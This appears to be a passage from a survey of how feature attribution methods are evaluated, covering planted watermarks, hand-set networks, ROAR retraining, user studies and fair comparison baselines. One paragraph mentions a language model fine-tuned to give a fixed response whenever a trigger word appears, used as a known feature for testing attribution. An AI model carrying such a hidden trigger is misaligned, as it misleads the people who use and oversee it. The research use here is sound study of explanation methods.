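In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned one of two labels to each photograph in a set showing pairs of similar bird species, so that the bird in a photograph no longer predicted its label. They then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture, and left the others unchanged.

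Because the labels are randomised, a network must use the alteration to succeed. If each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. When $r$ is one half, this is 50 per cent, and the network's chance of reaching 95 per cent on 200 test images is about $10^{-44}$.

Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 got above 95 per cent. For these, they measured how much of the attribution fell inside the altered region $R$:

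$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best of five methods, with an average of 69 per cent, but the region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so random scores would have reached about 40. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at registering its absence, although a missing watermark tells the network just as much. The region $R$ therefore has to include every place where an alteration could have appeared.

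For text, the researchers changed all the articles in a beer review to "the" if its randomly assigned label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network classified over 97 per cent of reviews correctly. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words, and some researchers treat these weights as attributions. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the total attention weight, compared with their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Models with a built-in selector did much better, picking out the articles nearly perfectly in almost every setting. However, when only half of a review had articles that matched the label, some of these models also selected articles from the other half.

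A deletion score depends only on the input, the model and the attribution, so a method can search for the attribution that maximises it. The share above also depends on $R$, which the method never receives, so the method can't optimise this test directly. Zhou and Shah's beam search, which beat every rival on its target metric, was the sole leader in only one of six tests of this kind.

Tests built around known features are less realistic, a limitation that *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) acknowledges in its own artificial data and models. A method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler cue. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train one that must use known features and check that their chosen method finds them.

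### Networks with hand-set weights

Random labels ensure that a network uses some of what the experimenters planted, but not necessarily all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted informative objects at both the centre and the edge of an image. The trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that treated both as relevant would have penalised an attribution for correctly ignoring the centre.

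They therefore set by hand the weights of a 17-layer network with about 675,000 parameters. The network counts the pixels of several known colours to find the most common one. Every coloured pixel matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. A method fails if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is below 0.5. LIME passed or failed depending on which algorithm divided the image into regions. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed when they used black as the replacement value and passed when they used the exact dark grey of the background.

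Those two passes are weak evidence for the methods. Integrated gradients, with the background colour as its reference, assigns zero attribution to every background pixel, whatever the network does. In the version of the test that ignores the sign of a contribution, a map that marks every pixel that differs from the background would get a perfect score, although it uses no information from the network. The correct replacement value was part of the hidden answer, and nobody would know it for a real photograph.

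Taking signs into account makes the test harder. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but failed when it also had to distinguish pixels that counted for the class from those that counted against it. A failure is more informative than a pass, because one network is enough to show that a method isn't faithful for all networks of that type.

Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check standard metrics. They ranked the attribution methods by each metric and by F1 score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for the original network and for a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do.

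| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the second network, the insertion ranking of the methods was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This fits Picard and colleagues' finding that most of the insertion score comes from unnatural images.

### Answer keys that suit some methods

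*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The collection is useful for finding faults. On one network, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a popular software library, but zero error when the researchers applied the method as its inventors recommended.

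But the answer key itself can favour a method. For most of the tabular data, Lee and colleagues define the correct attribution as the change in output when a feature becomes zero, which is occlusion with a zero replacement. When features interact, they also have to choose which one to remove first. Suppose a credit score is three times a person's salary if the person is old and equal to the salary if the person is young. For an old person with a salary of 1, the score is 3. Coding "old" as 1 and "young" as 0 gives these attributions:

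| Convention | Salary | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove salary first (the benchmark's answer) | 3 | 0 |
| Remove age group first | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 |

A program that computed Shapley values perfectly would get this question wrong. On the hand-built networks with such interactions, integrated gradients and gradient times input had no error, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.073. For features that cancel each other, the benchmark removes the cancelling feature first, and the sampling method had the lowest error. The benchmark's answers can therefore still favor some methods even when they are hidden from all of them.

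The number of planted features also affects the scores. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. On the more reliable of two versions, occlusion placed all of its attribution on the trigger and scored 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. A single decisive word is the ideal case for occlusion. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, occlusion would give both copies a score of zero. Fairer tests would include duplicates and features that work only in combination.

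*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) presents *DiFull*, a test in which the experimenters know which pixels can't affect a class score. They put four photographs in a grid and cut the network's connections so that each class score depends on only one of them. Gradients for the other three are exactly zero, so gradient methods do almost perfectly by construction. Grad-CAM wrongly credits a second photograph of the same class as well, even though that photograph can't affect the score. The test is good at exposing such errors, but it can't show whether a method finds the right pixels within the right photograph.

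### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing networks on kinds of images they weren't trained on. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains networks from scratch on the altered images. The more important the removed pixels were, the lower these networks' accuracy should be. Because the flat colour appears throughout training, the networks can learn that it carries no information.

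A network that classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed at random, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to it. Under ROAR, which includes this retraining, the gradient and integrated gradients did no better than random scores. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

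Retraining should also reduce the advantage a method gets from using the same replacement value as the metric. A method that paints patches grey measures how the original network responds to grey patches, and the retrained networks respond to them differently.

The main objection is that the test can fail when features are redundant. Suppose two features are exact copies and the original network uses only one. A correct attribution ranks that feature first, but after ROAR removes it, a new network can learn from the other copy and lose no accuracy. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test would then reject a correct attribution. An attribution that ranked both copies at the top would score better, even though the original network ignores one of them.

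Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when an input contains several copies of the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal, since a sudden drop would reveal the redundancy. These measurements help to explain a ROAR curve, but they don't show which copy the original network used. ROAR mainly measures where a dataset holds information about the label.

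*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If an attribution highlights a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which the retrained model might still recognise the species.

ROAR also rewards smooth heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, where lower counts as better.

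| Pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels can hide a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the bird to recognise it. The rectangle therefore looks like an excellent attribution, even though neither removal uses any information about a network.

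Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of real attribution methods. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant of ROAR from Rong and colleagues, in 78 of 81. Some of these improvements were small, and the 81 results aren't independent because the comparisons reuse the same datasets. Still, the pattern is clear enough that a smooth method's lead on ROAR should be checked against blurred versions of the other methods' heatmaps.

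### Usefulness to people

Even a correct attribution may not help anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier had chosen the right label. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. Some images were ordinary, and others had small alterations designed to fool the classifier. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

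| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, although one contained no information about the classifier. Showing people three similar training images helped more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but on dog breeds people did worse with these images than with no explanation. Usefulness depends on the task, so a user study supports a claim about the task it tested, not about attribution in general.

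Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people's accuracy correlated with three common automatic measures of how well a heatmap matches a box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This is good evidence that an explanation can point at the object without helping the user. However, sometimes only two people saw a given image with a given explanation, so accuracy per image is a coarse measure, which would hide part of any real relationship. The correlations also compare images within one method, so they can't show whether methods with higher average scores help people more. The study did not test the deletion or insertion metrics.

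A user study can match a method too, as Yeh and colleagues' test with picture-and-caption images did.

### Comparison methods that a fair paper includes

A high score has several possible explanations besides a better attribution, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Comparison method | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random scores as smooth as the new method's | The metric rewards the shape of the map |
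| A map made without the model | The metric rewards something in the image |
| A direct search for the best score | The lead comes from optimising the metric |
| Older methods with the same settings | The lead comes from a setting |

Random scores are a common comparison, but they usually highlight scattered pixels, so Song and colleagues' rectangle is a harder and fairer comparison for a method that highlights connected areas. For the second row, Hooker and colleagues used an edge-detection filter, and Poppi and colleagues' Fake-CAM serves the same purpose. The direct search can be as simple as Hase and colleagues' random search, which beat LIME on sufficiency.

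The last row is the hardest to get right because attribution methods have so many settings. Rao and colleagues show how much the choice of layer can matter. Researchers usually apply gradient methods to the pixels, but they apply Grad-CAM to the network's last convolutional layer, where the features already correspond roughly to objects. Grad-CAM therefore explains only a small part of the network, which is an easier task.

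One test used a grid of four photographs of different classes, left the network's connections intact, and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. When applied to the pixels, gradient methods credited the wrong photographs nearly as often as the right one. When applied to the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Comparing each method at its usual layer would have made the effect of the layer look like a difference between the methods.

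Smoothing had a similar effect. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel scores from integrated gradients with a wide filter, and the result beat Grad-CAM on VGG11, an image classifier, even though it still explained the whole network. The blur also helped gradient times input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, so a setting that is fair for one network may not be fair for another.

Comparing methods under identical settings can also be unfair. Grad-CAM performs poorly at early layers, where people don't normally use it, so a comparison using only those layers would favour the other methods. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each method twice, once with its usual settings and once with the shared ones.

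The replacement value should also be chosen as carefully for the older methods as for the new one. In AttributionLab, changing it from black to dark grey turned two failures into passes. If a new method used the right grey while the older ones kept their default black, it would appear more faithful for that reason alone. The older methods should also get as many queries to the model as the new one, and researchers should try as many settings for them, on the same validation data. Gevaert and colleagues' guidelines start with choosing a comparison method, before choosing metrics, which makes it harder to pick a weak one after seeing the scores. Neutral comparison studies reduce this bias further because their authors have no method of their own to promote.

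### What authors have disclosed

Some authors say that a metric matches their method. Yeh and colleagues disclosed this for infidelity and added a test with people. The REAL-X paper disclosed it for EVAL-X and added the radiologists' rankings. Sicre's slides disclose it for Opti-CAM, and the Opti-CAM paper adds insertion and deletion scores.

Other papers explain what a metric rewards without saying that it favours their own method. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) derives what gradient-based methods for training data should approximate, namely the size and sign of the effects that researchers measure by training a finished model further. The paper chooses its metric accordingly. If $a$ is the list of measured effects and $\hat a$ the list of estimates, both scaled to length one, then

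$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\hat a^{\top} a$$

so a high cosine similarity $\hat a^{\top} a$ means a small error. Unlike the linear datamodeling score, this metric changes if a method adds a constant to all its estimates. The match is fair because all the methods aim at the same quantity. The paper also reports rank correlations, with similar results, but these use the same measured effects and so don't test whether those effects are the right target.

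*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested a suspected bias in ROAR that worked against its new method, InputIBA. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation scored slightly better than InputIBA, and the researchers suspected that this was because those methods produce smoother maps. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the gap closed. This test is more useful than a warning alone because it measures the effect of the suspected bias. Authors could run the same test when a bias favours their own method, by giving rival methods the property that raises the score.

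These examples are too few to show how common such disclosures are, and readers of a paper can easily miss one that appears in slides.

### What a disclosure should contain

An adequate disclosure belongs next to the results it affects and contains four things:

- the ingredients that the method and the metric share, such as the quantity, the kind of removal, the sets of features removed together or a trained evaluator
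- who proposed the metric
- which settings and design choices the authors tuned on it
- results on at least one unmatched test that the authors fixed before seeing any scores

Fixing the last test in advance guards against selective reporting. For an invented method called RegionRank, a short statement could cover all four: "RegionRank searches for regions that raise the class score on a blurred canvas, so it uses the same quantity and replacement value as the insertion metric. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed that metric, and we tuned the number of regions on it. On a planted-watermark test that we registered before running any experiments, RegionRank placed 58 per cent of its attribution in the right area, compared with 61 per cent for RISE."
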